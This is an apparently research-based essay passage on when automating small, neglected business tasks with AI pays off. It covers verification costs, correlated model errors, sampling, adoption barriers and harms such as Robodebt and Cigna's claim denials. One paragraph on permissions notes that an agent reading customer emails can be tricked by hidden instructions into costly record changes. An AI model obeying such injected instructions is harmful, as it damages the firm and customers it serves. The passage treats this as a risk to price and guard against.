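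In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four models on six document tasks from regulated finance. All four extracted fixed fields, such as a fund's management fee, without a mistake. They did worst at reconciling a balance with a log of 15 to 24 transactions, getting only 80% of the answers right. Yet software can check that task easily, because once the transactions are in a table, a program can add them up exactly. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so results on real documents would probably be worse.

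Ahuja then calculated how much of the output a person would have to read to keep the remaining errors below 1%. If the model gave only answers, the person had to read all of them, because nothing showed which were safe to skip. If it also had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%. On summaries of real filings, however, the stated confidence was almost useless as a guide. Halving the reading would save a lot of money on work that people already do, but the freight check would still cost more than it is worth, because reading 49% of the outputs at $3.00 each comes to $1.47 per invoice.

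### Models that check models

A second model could check the output for a few cents. Suppose the first model gets 50 cases in 1,000 wrong, and the checker is also wrong 5% of the time. The checker would miss only two or three of the 50 if the two models' errors were unrelated, but 30 if it repeated 60% of the first model's mistakes.

Different models often seem to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had models grade texts, such as essays and chatbot replies, that people had already graded. They compared language models with two much cheaper models that only choose among fixed answers. When one of the cheap models was most confident and disagreed with the human graders, the language models gave the same answer as the cheap model 96% of the time. If the errors had been unrelated, the rate would have been about 50%. Part of this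 agreement may come from a shared tendency to grade more harshly than people do. Sending the cheap model's uncertain cases to a language model cut costs, but it raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single model.

Choosing more capable models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Asking a model to check its own output did little in Ahuja's tests. Adding this second pass to citations and stated confidence cut human reading only from 49% to 44% and didn't improve accuracy. The remaining errors stayed below 1% in 16 of 20 configurations with the second pass and in 17 without it.

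A checker is more useful when it has information the first model didn't have. A second model that reads the same freight invoice may misread the same smudged weight, whereas a program that compares the weight with the warehouse's record would catch the mistake.

### Checking a sample

A firm that can't afford to check every output can check a random sample of fixed size, which costs the same however many cases there are. Checking 300 invoices at $3.00 each costs $900, or 1.5 cents per invoice for a company with 60,000. The same sample would cost a firm with 600 invoices $1.50 per invoice, so sampling helps mainly firms with many similar cases.

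If the true error rate is p, the chance that 300 random cases contain no errors is (1 − p)^300. At a rate of 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a firm that finds no errors in 300 cases can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For n cases without an error, the limit is about 3/n, which makes better models "harder to audit", as *The Verification Tax* (2026) puts it. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 error-free cases and costs $9,000.

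Suppose the company samples 300 of the invoices that its model passed. About 0.6% of them are missed overcharges, so the sample has a 15% chance of containing none. If it did contain none, the company could rule out a rate above 1%, but a rate of 1% would mean about 570 missed overcharges a year, worth $23,000, which is almost as much as the model earns.

Sampling parts of one long document is riskier still. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a document with 40 claims, two of them false, and a reader who checks five. The reader misses both false claims 76% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reader would have to check 31 claims.

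A sample can miss rare, costly errors. Suppose one automated reply in 10,000 does $50,000 of damage, perhaps by telling a customer that a dangerous product is safe. The average cost is $5 a reply, far more than most small tasks are worth, but a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including such a reply.

Error rates also change, for instance when a carrier redesigns its invoices or the developer replaces the model, so a sample from January may not reflect the error rate in June. Firms can keep sampling, but small samples make changes slow to detect. If the error rate rises from 1% to 5%, a weekly sample of 20 has a 64% chance of containing an error, compared with 18% before the rise.

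Errors may also cluster. If the model misreads every invoice from one carrier out of 200, only 0.5% of all invoices are wrong, and a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of including none of that carrier's invoices. Checking two invoices from each carrier would cost $1,200 and find the problem. Deliberate errors are harder to catch, because a carrier that learns which overcharges the model approves can make more of them.

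The person who checks the sample can be wrong too. One of Ahuja's answer keys contained a mistake, so two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because it agreed with the key. A reviewer who reads only what the model read will also miss whatever the documents leave out, so the auditors who measure SNAP errors re-interview the households in their random sample and collect new information.

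### Exceptions

An exception is a case that the automated route cannot settle and passes to a person. A mortgage start-up once tried to automate as much of its loan approval as it could. Its engineers correctly estimated that they could handle at least 90% of the conditions that loans have to meet, counted by how often each came up. But most loans still needed a person because they had at least one uncommon feature, such as income from alimony or a side job, a half-finished roof repair, an ex-spouse on the title, or the extra paperwork for a government-backed loan. As a result, the company couldn't give most applicants the instant answer it had wanted to offer.

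Suppose a loan has to meet 20 conditions, and software can settle each one 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, only 12% of loans get through without human review. At 99% per condition, 82% do. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the last few percentage points, which are also usually the most expensive to gain.

The start-up's exceptions were also slow to handle because the conditions depended on one another. One document might be acceptable only if another was missing, so a person settling a single point had to understand the whole application.

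One person can oversee many cases when exceptions are few, can wait, and can be understood without the rest of the file, as with freight invoices. A clerk who works seven hours a day and spends 12 minutes on each of the 4.4% of invoices that the model flags can cover about 800 invoices a day. If 70% of the cases needed 40 minutes each, the clerk could cover only 15 a day. The model must also recognise exceptions, which the British government's consultation tool often failed to do.

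Exceptions do less damage to tasks that nobody did before than to existing work. A lender owes every applicant an answer, and exceptions kept the mortgage start-up from achieving most of what it was trying to do. A company that uses a model to check invoices for overcharges can pay the ones the model can't read, as it did before. If 5% of invoices are unreadable and no more likely to be wrong than the rest, the company loses 5% of the overcharges it would have recovered.

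### When to leave output unchecked

A firm can leave output unchecked when each error costs little, people will notice errors without looking for them, and it can undo what the model did. The errors must cost less in total than the automation saves. If sorting a letter saves 5 cents and the model mislabels 3% of letters, the average mistake must cost less than $1.67, before counting set-up costs.

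| Output | Loss from an error | Does it come to light? | Can the firm undo it? | Leave unchecked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label that routes a letter | A short delay | Yes, the wrong department gets it | Yes | Yes, unless the letter may be urgent |
| Colour in a product listing | A returned item | Yes, the customer complains | Yes | Yes |
| Ingredients in a product listing | Possibly an illness | Perhaps only after the harm | No | No |
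| Dispute sent to a carrier | A few minutes of the carrier's time | Yes, the carrier objects | Yes | Only if baseless disputes are rare |
| Payment to a new bank account | The whole amount | Often too late | Rarely | No |

Firms learn of some errors only when those errors hurt the person who would report them. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund complains, but one who gets a refund by mistake usually doesn't. A firm that relies on complaints will therefore underestimate how often its model is too generous.

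Firms can safely leave more outputs unchecked by changing what the model is allowed to do. For example, it could query a charge instead of withholding payment, or schedule a refund for the next day so that staff can still cancel it. Firms can also limit how much the model does before someone checks its work. A mistake in the instructions that costs $5 a case would cost $300,000 over 60,000 cases. Running the first 1,000 cases and reading a sample before continuing would limit the loss to $5,000.

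## Why adoption is slower than prices suggest

In August 2025, Anthropic's business customers used its models most for the kinds of work that cost them the most per request. If price decided what firms automate, one would expect them to use the models most for the work that costs least.

For *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 1 million requests and replies from Anthropic's API, which lets firms' own software use a model and is billed by the token. The sample came from customers who accounted for about half of the API's traffic. An automated classifier matched each request to a task in the Labor Department's O*NET catalogue, and the researchers compared each task's average cost with how often it came up.

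Among broad occupational groups, those whose tasks cost 1% more had about 3% more usage. At that rate, tasks that cost 50% more would come up 3.4 times as often. Computing and mathematical tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks and made up 44% of the traffic.

More expensive tasks are used more often overall because models write code well and coding takes many tokens. When Appel and colleagues compared tasks within the same occupational group and controlled for how people work with the model on them, more expensive tasks were used less. A task that cost 1% more was used 0.29% less often, so cutting a task's price by 10% would raise its use by only about 3%. They call this result preliminary and conclude that what a model can do and what the result is worth matter more to businesses than the cost of tokens.

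The 0.29 elasticity measures the response to token prices, but the demand formula needs the response to the whole cost of a task. If 0.29 were the right figure for the formula, new work would supply about 21% of the gain after a tenfold fall in cost, and never more than 29%, which would count heavily against the idea that most of AI's value lies in new work. In the freight example, though, inference is only $0.05 of the $0.56 that an automated check costs, or 9%. If the company's use had an elasticity of 1 with respect to the whole cost, its elasticity with respect to token prices alone would be only 0.09. Appel and colleagues also compared different tasks at one moment and did not track one task as it got cheaper.

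The data also contain only tasks that somebody attempted. Suppose one job costs $1 in tokens and is worth 50 cents, and another costs $1 and is worth $20. Only the second appears in Anthropic's records, so expensive jobs look more valuable than they are on average. Cheap jobs can also be missing, because a firm with 10,000 freight bills that can't recover the set-up cost sends no requests, however little each would cost. The finding is good evidence about firms that have already connected a model to their software, but weak evidence about what stops other firms from doing so.

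The bottom 80% of task categories account for 10.5% of usage. Some of those tasks are rare. Appel and colleagues suggest that a single barrier, such as a missing approval or internal data the firm can't access, may be enough to block other tasks.

### Information in the wrong place

To check a freight bill, a model needs the agreed rates. Some may be in a contract, a later discount may be in an email, and the depot manager may remember another arrangement from a phone call.

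Sarah Constantin worked in 2016 and 2017 at Palantir, which combines its customers' scattered data into one system. *The Great Data Integration Schlep* (Constantin, 2024) describes factories where records are on paper or in a machine that the neighboring team can't access. She had heard of a major aerospace manufacturer that kept its quality test results as scans of handwritten forms, which made it hard to look for trends.

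Once someone has the data, they still have to clean it. Constantin's example is a table with two identical columns. They may be copies of one sensor's readings, in which case an engineer can delete one, or they may come from two sensors that gave the same readings because a setting was off. The table doesn't show which, so somebody has to ask a person who knows the machine.

In her experience, getting people to hand the data over was a large part of the work. Selling a big company several million dollars' worth of software could be easier than getting the access needed to deliver it. Some employees feared that the tool would replace them or make their work look bad, some departments did not want to share with rivals, and others were just busy. The effort grew roughly in line with the amount of data. Palantir dealt with this by sending at least a third of its staff to work at customers' sites.

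Connecting data sources is a serious cost for a small task. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs three seven-hour days to connect each source, a check that uses invoices, rates and delivery records costs $6,300 to connect, before the firm pays for any inference.

Sometimes a useful question goes unanswered only because the data is missing. In an older blog post for Communications of the ACM, the database researcher Michael Stonebraker recalls asking analysts at one company whether beer sales rose and fell with the weather. They thought it was a great question but had no weather data in their system. He estimated that a typical large company has more than 5,000 operational data sources.

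Appel and colleagues found signs of the same problem in Anthropic's traffic. Across tasks, outputs twice as long came with inputs roughly six times as long, and tasks with long outputs tend to be the complicated ones. Customers pay for every input token, so they have little reason to send more than the model needs. The background for a programming job is usually in one code repository, while part of the background for a sales strategy is in the heads of account managers and people outside the company.

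This matters a great deal for checks that depend on the firm's past promises, but less for neglected tasks whose output is a label or a yes-or-no answer.

### Adapting a general system to one firm

Brookings calls the work of fitting a general AI system to a particular use the "last mile". It estimates that even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work with computer vision, and that a firm with more than a million employees could not justify automating the last 15%. Spending on other software is similarly lopsided, with 250 firms accounting for 85% of what American companies spent on developing their own software between 2009 and 2018.

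A language model that works from written instructions costs far less to set up than those vision systems. But the firm still has to supply its own rates, forms and test cases, and it can't share the cost of preparing them with the service's other customers.

Cheaper inference doesn't lower these costs. Brookings argues more generally that data and staff become the bottleneck when computing gets cheaper faster than they do.

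### Permission

A clerk who chases a $4 underpayment already has an email address and a login for the accounts, because their main job requires them. An agent starts with neither, and somebody has to decide what it may see and change.

Big companies are slow to adopt even ordinary software. Constantin found that departments' security policies sometimes contradicted one another, and one company she worked with required suppliers to spend over $1 million of their own money on a secure room before it would close the sale.

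One reader of her essay commented that a company can presumably give an AI system at least as much access as it gives its employees. Another replied that banks grant access project by project and require a chain of signatures so that someone is accountable, and that somebody would have to be comfortable signing for an agent. Agents also carry risks that clerks don't. An agent that reads customers' emails can mistake instructions hidden in one for the firm's own, and a trick that works on one copy of the agent will probably work on all of them.

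The size of this risk depends on what the agent can access, and a tiny task may need wide access. Suppose the agent that chases underpayments can change customers' records, and that in one run out of 20,000 somebody tricks it into a change that costs the firm $50,000. That adds an average of $2.50 to the cost of each run. If two runs in three succeed, the risk costs $3.75 for each $4 recovered. Inference costs another 70 cents, so the task loses money. The firm could remove most of the danger by letting the agent only read the accounts and draft emails, but someone has to set up and maintain that restriction, and their time adds to the fixed cost.

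### Work arranged around people

Gwern (2024), in *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, argues that existing organisations have few valuable "AI-shaped holes". A company that badly needed something like a language model would have failed long before language models existed. The companies that survived could get by with people, so their jobs and procedures fit people.

He calls the result "automation as colonization wave". Steam and the internet were enormously valuable but took a long time to have large effects, because existing organisations were stuck in their habits or actively resisted, and new ones had to grow and replace them.

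At a Palantir customer, Constantin saw a department of about ten data scientists whose job was to produce a single risk score for another department. The head of that second department didn't trust statistics and threw the score away, so it would have been just as useless if a model had produced it for a cent.

### Explaining the task

Some work is hard to hand over to anyone. Gwern suggests imagining a capable person who would do the task for free but has amnesia and communicates only by email. If you couldn't get useful work out of that person, the model's lack of intelligence isn't the problem. Some companies that supply remote assistants require new clients to take a short course on how to use one.

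His own example was a short essay on why cats bite people who are stroking them. He spent an hour or two on it and valued it at about $100, of which the models he consulted contributed less than 5%. He thought the same models, given access to his notes, earlier essays and files, could probably have written it from a one-sentence prompt. He would have paid $100 an essay for that, or perhaps $1,000 a month, but he was spending about $50.

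Gwern was writing about the chatbots of 2024, which worked in a browser tab. Agents that search and edit a whole folder of files are now common, so he could probably arrange much of this today, though arranging it would still take effort.

If a job that people already do takes ten minutes, explaining it takes two hours, and checking each result takes two minutes, handing it over saves time after 15 cases. A neglected task is harder to explain because nobody has a procedure to write down. At a company that never checked its freight bills, someone first has to find out how the carriers' surcharges are supposed to work.

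### Tasks that belong to nobody

A firm's losses from a neglected task are often spread across many places. Suppose the hypothetical freight company has 30 depots. The $72,000 a year it loses to overcharges is $2,400 per depot, and no depot manager would pay $15,000 to stop a loss of that size.

The accounts department could use a model to check all the invoices, but it pays them out of the transport budget. Buying the model and assigning a clerk to the flagged invoices would raise the accounts department's costs by $33,840 and cut the transport department's spending by $57,600. The company would save $23,760, but the manager who arranged it would go over budget.

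The books don't show the problem either, because they have a line for freight but none for overcharges that nobody noticed. If the company spends $12 million a year on freight, the money recovered is about 0.5% of that, and a modest change in the price of diesel would hide it. Replacing a clerk, by contrast, removes a salary from the budget, which the manager can point to. The cost of inference is also easy to see, as the companies that capped their employees' AI spending in 2026 found.

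Managers therefore probably favour savings on existing work over new work of equal value, though nobody appears to have measured how strongly. Current AI use is consistent with this preference. Bonney and colleagues found that American firms with AI most often use it in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), and that distribution, production and sourcing are among the functions least likely to use it. Freight checks and small supplier contracts belong to distribution and sourcing. Those functions also involve physical goods and older software, so ownership may not explain the low use.

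### How far adoption has gone

Surveys give very different answers to the question of how many firms use AI, mostly because they ask different people different things.

| Who answered | When | What they were asked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| American firms of all sizes, Census Bureau | September–October 2026 | Any use in a business function in the last two weeks | 24.6% |
| The same survey, firms with 250 or more employees | Average of six surveys to October 2026 | The same | 40.7% |
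| Executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries | November 2025–January 2026 | Whether the firm uses AI | 69% |
| American workers, Census Bureau | March 2026 | Use at work for any of 11 tasks | 55% |

The first figure, 17.3% in November 2025, comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Census Bureau's survey counts a shop with three employees the same as a bank with 30,000. Bonney and colleagues found that the 18% of firms using AI last winter had 32% of the employees.

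Measured adoption also depends on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. When it asked instead about "any of its business functions", the share jumped to about 18% (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). According to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an executive order led the Bureau to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence or SI" on 19 October 2026. More firms now answer that they don't know whether they use it (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, 2026). Comparisons of adoption rates across either change are unreliable.

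Spending records suggest wider use. More than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The figure appears to come from Ramp, a corporate card company whose customers may not be typical businesses.

The measured effects of AI are small. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed the executives in the table, who work in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 90% reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's employment over the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity. For the next three years they expected, on average, 1.4% higher productivity, 0.8% higher output and 0.7% fewer jobs. American employees who answered the same questions expected 0.5% more jobs.

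Tabarrok reports that in a Census Bureau survey last winter, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their headcount, 2.3% said AI had increased it and 2.0% said AI had reduced it. A Federal Reserve (2026) study of job postings also found no significant effect on the labour market, although it could not rule out harm to particular occupations that was offset by gains elsewhere.

### Whether surveys could detect new work

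Yotzov and colleagues asked about productivity, defined as sales per employee. The freight company that recovers $57,600 of overcharges has the same sales and number of employees as before. So an executive who answered the question as worded would correctly report no effect, even though the company's profit had risen by $23,760.

Even a question about profit would probably not reveal the gain from the freight check. At a company with $200 million in sales, that gain is about 0.01% of sales. The company would need 42 such tasks to gain 0.5%, and an executive answering from memory might still call that no effect.

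The U.S. Census Bureau asked workers who had used AI at work in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to finish their work without it. A quarter said less than an hour and 31% said one to two hours, according to *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). The question has no good answer for someone who used AI for a task they would otherwise have skipped. The survey misses the new work if they answer zero, and if they answer with the hours the task would have taken by hand, it counts hours they would never have spent as time saved.

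Research on jobs has a similar gap. Brookings' *Research on AI and the Labor Market* points out that studies of labour demand naturally look at occupations that already exist, so they can miss new kinds of work. The Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) describes broad agreement in Washington that the government should measure AI better. But in its plan the administration asks the statistical agencies to study the labour market, and automating a task that nobody was ever employed to do has no effect on that market.

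Some kinds of new work would show up in the surveys. When the online retailer's AI raised sales by up to 16.3%, sales per employee rose too. And if neglected tasks were already worth several per cent of revenue at a typical firm, it is unlikely that nine in ten executives would report no effect. The results are therefore evidence that gains of that size were not common by January 2026, but they are equally consistent with many small gains and with none.

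The reasons early adopters gave for adopting AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper reported by TechInformed. Firms predict their own use of AI much better. Late in 2025, just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

### A normal delay or a short one

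Delays like these are normal for a technology with many uses. Electricity reached American farms over 30 years after it reached the cities, and the personal computer took about 20 years to spread from its first mass-market buyers to most American homes, according to Appel and colleagues. Constantin makes the same comparison with office computers, which executives had to decide to buy and staff had to find uses for, one at a time.

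Waiting can also make sense for a firm that could profitably adopt AI now, because setup will be cheaper next year. Suppose a company has 30,000 freight bills, and the model would bring in $12,380 a year after inference, review and $7,000 of upkeep. Setup costs $40,000 today and will cost $20,000 in a year. Over five years, the company would gain $21,900 by starting now and $29,520 by waiting. The company with 60,000 bills would lose by waiting, because it would give up $31,760 to save $20,000 on setup.

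The opposing view is that agents will do the tedious work that causes the delay. Another of Constantin's commenters, who works in the software industry, expected AI to speed up data integration by orders of magnitude and the delay to last a few years at most. In Constantin's own trials in 2024, asking a model to reformat a file took her longer than writing a script, but models have improved greatly since then. Adoption is also fast by historical standards. Appel and colleagues estimate that AI reached a level of use in two years that took the internet about five. The Census Bureau reports that the share of firms using AI rose by 7.3 percentage points in eleven months. At that pace, half of American firms would be using it around the end of 2029.

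Agents can lower the engineering costs. If an agent cut the freight company's set-up cost from $40,000 to $4,000, the break-even volume would fall from 23,000 invoices a year to about 12,100. If it also cut yearly upkeep from $7,000 to $3,000, the break-even volume would fall to about 5,900, and automation would save money for the firm with 10,000 invoices.

The other obstacles depend on people's decisions. An agent can reformat the carriers' rate sheets overnight, but someone has to give it access to them, and it has no record of a discount that a depot manager agreed to by phone. A better agent also doesn't change whose budget pays for the check. A firm held back mainly by engineering may therefore adopt agents quickly, while one whose departments don't share data may hardly adopt them at all.

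New firms can avoid some of this by designing their work around agents from the start, as Gwern's account suggests. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms use AI more. But if much of the gain has to come through new firms, it will arrive only as fast as they take business from old ones.

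## Small decisions about people

A customer who pays an invoice $4 short keeps the money as long as chasing it costs more than $4. Once an AI agent can recover it for 70 cents, the firm will ask for it. That customer owes the money, but cheap automation also lets organisations pursue people who owe nothing, and refuse valid requests, far more often.

The need for human attention has protected people affected by small decisions in two ways. It made small claims against them unprofitable to pursue, so organisations dropped the doubtful ones along with the good ones. It also meant that someone read the file at least once before making a decision, and might notice that it was wrong. The objection to automating neglected tasks is that it removes both protections.

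### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. The Department of Human Services had long compared the earnings that recipients reported with the pay figures that employers gave the tax office. When the two didn't match, a compliance officer contacted the recipient, examined the file and could use legal powers to get information from the employer. Officers had time for about 20,000 of these reviews a year, so they never looked at most mismatches.

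In 2015 the department began to replace this work with the scheme Australians call Robodebt. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission, later described the changes in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. The tax office figure became the main source of income information, and the department could raise a debt on it without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. The software spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, which might not be the period the person had worked. By late 2016 the department was starting about 20,000 reviews a week, as many as it used to do in a year.

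Averaging income over a year can create a debt that a person doesn't owe. Suppose a shop worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. She had no income while she was claiming, so she received the right amount. But if her employer's record covers the whole year, the software averages her income to A$500 a fortnight, which would cut each benefit payment by A$200. Over 13 fortnights it calculates an overpayment of A$2,600, and a 10% penalty adds A$260.

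Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation that the method assumed earnings were stable all year. That is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Recipients now had to prove the department wrong. They had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, although the department had the power to demand the same records, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The work of resolving a doubtful case had moved from the department's officers to recipients, and those who gave up owed the money.

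The department raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the Royal Commission. It pursued about 381,000 of these people, often through private debt collectors. The scheme was heavily criticised in public by the end of 2016, but the government kept it until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt based on averaging. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

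The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in a preface that the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), which covers six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, came three years later.

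Robodebt is evidence about the risks of making cheap decisions at scale, but it used a simple rule, not a learned model, so it doesn't indicate how often a language model would be wrong. When officers did the reviews, a bad method could harm only as many people as they had time to handle. The department's results also gave poor warning of errors, because a false debt that somebody paid would have looked like money recovered.

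### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Reviewing small claims was once a neglected task in the strict sense at the American health insurer Cigna. Refusing a claim on medical grounds normally took a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars. Alan Muney, a former Cigna executive, told the non-profit newsroom ProPublica that it was cheaper to pay small claims. Muney's team listed the tests and procedures that Cigna would accept for each illness. Software flagged the claims that didn't match this list, which Cigna called PXDX, and company doctors signed the denials in batches.

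In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months' work for about 75 doctors.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. Until then it had paid for every such test without looking at the file. Its officials estimated that the change would cause more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. In another document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial.

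Cigna has not published an error rate for its nerve test denials, but suppose, for illustration, that a fifth were wrong. Of the 17,800 people denied each year, 3,560 would wrongly go without payment, and only 890 would appeal. Even if every appeal were justified and succeeded, three quarters of the mistakes would stand. A firm usually loses money when its automation makes a mistake, but here the insurer keeps $135 for each mistake that nobody contests. Its own estimate of k, the expected cost of review and error, would therefore leave out most of the harm.

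Appealing also takes persistence. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor read his first appeal and upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and does not deny anyone care because the reviews come after treatment. Muney argued that manually reviewing every denial would add to the cost of medicine, and that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care. He has a point, since premiums also pay for unneeded tests. But the gain depends on whether the list is right for the individual patient, and former Cigna doctors said the claims they denied lacked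 even basic facts such as race and gender.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because doctors used the system. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that an insurer breaks such a promise if an algorithm makes the decision and the director only "pushes the button". A judge deciding a motion to dismiss takes the patients' allegations as true, so he did not determine what Cigna's doctors had done. In its later answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" at all.

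Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment. He also found that three of the six patients could not challenge the use of PxDx, because they did not oppose Cigna's evidence that their claims had never gone through it. A fourth, Randall Rentsch, had received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx. He says he did not learn that Cigna used it to review claims until ProPublica's article in 2023, when the deadline for part of his case had already passed.

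Two of the six patients remained in the case in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Both sides proposed a schedule, running to March 2027, for filing arguments on whether the two can sue on behalf of a larger class. More than three years after the first suit, the California court had not decided whether the denials were lawful. Another class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

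### What the law requires in late 2026

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must let the person get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

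Firms could try to avoid the rule by having an employee confirm whatever the software recommends. The EU Court of Justice limited this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Drozd applied a different law to a different contract, but he also considered who really made the decision.

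A refused loan clearly counts as a significant effect under Article 22, but a refused $60 refund almost certainly doesn't. The article therefore leaves out a large share of neglected tasks, no matter how many people the mistakes affect in total.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of a wider simplification of EU digital law. In March 2026 a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that had opposed the change.

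For uses it classifies as high-risk, the EU's AI Act adds duties such as keeping logs, managing risks and arranging human oversight. These uses include software that sorts CVs and credit scoring that can deny people a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley. They now start on 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and other stand-alone uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

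One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. In the meantime, an employer in the EU that rejects applicants by software alone still has to comply with Article 22.

Much of the relevant law in the United States is state law. California's health code requires a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to make any denial based on medical necessity. A 2024 amendment, in force since January 2025, expressly applies this rule to AI and other software, though software may still approve claims by itself.

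Under such a rule, if a proper review of a nerve test claim costs $300, reviewing 17,800 denials costs $5.3 million and saves $2.4 million, so the insurer would go back to paying for every test. The law would restore the old protection, and customers would pay for some unneeded tests through their premiums. A model that organized the patient's records for the doctor might bring the cost of a review below the break-even point of $135, and the insurer could then afford to have a doctor review each denial.

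### When the other side automates too

Applying for a job used to take an evening, which limited how many applications people sent, but a model can now write the letter and adapt the CV. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 applications a minute, 45% more than a year earlier. AI is probably only part of the reason, because people also apply more when jobs are scarce and when sites offer one-click applications.

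Suppose an employer gets 200 applications for a job. A recruiter spends five minutes reading each one, at $2.50 an application, and calls the best 20% for 20 minutes each, at $10 a call. The total is $900. If a model reads the applications instead, for $0.25 each including some checking, the total falls to $450. The next table shows how these totals change as the number of applications rises and the employer keeps calling the best 20%.

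| Applications | Recruiter reads them all | Model reads them, recruiter calls 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | $900 | $450 |
| 290 (45% more) | $1,305 | $653 |
| 400 (twice as many) | $1,800 | $900 |

When the number of applications doubles, the employer spends as much as it did before it had the model. It still has to keep the model, because working without it would cost $1,800. Nearly all of the increase comes from calling applicants rather than reading applications. The employer could call only the best 10%, but that would halve each applicant's chance of a call and give applicants a reason to send even more applications.

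A letter is also less useful to the employer once anyone can produce a good one. The economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied this in 2025 with data from Freelancer.com, where people bid for small jobs. Before language models, employers favoured applicants who had tailored their proposal to the job, and those applicants were more likely to finish it. After the site introduced a tool that writes proposals, tailoring no longer predicted whether an applicant would finish the job. Galdin and Silbert estimate that in a market without this signal, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a model of the market, and a firm that can test or interview applicants cheaply would be less affected.

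Claimants could gain more from their own automation than applicants do. An appeal over $135 is a neglected task for the patient, who would have to find the policy, get the records and write a letter. If a model did most of this for a few cents, far more than 5% of people might appeal. At $300 per review, 890 appeals against nerve test denials cost Cigna $267,000 a year. If about 45% of people appealed, the reviews would use up the whole $2.4 million, even if every appeal failed. An insurer that expected this would have a reason to deny fewer claims.

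The same tools would help people with bad claims, and the insurer might answer the letters with another model. A carrier that receives 2,640 automated disputes from the freight company could likewise use software to reject them all. Both firms would then pay for inference and still need a person to settle the real overcharges.

### What neglect costs people

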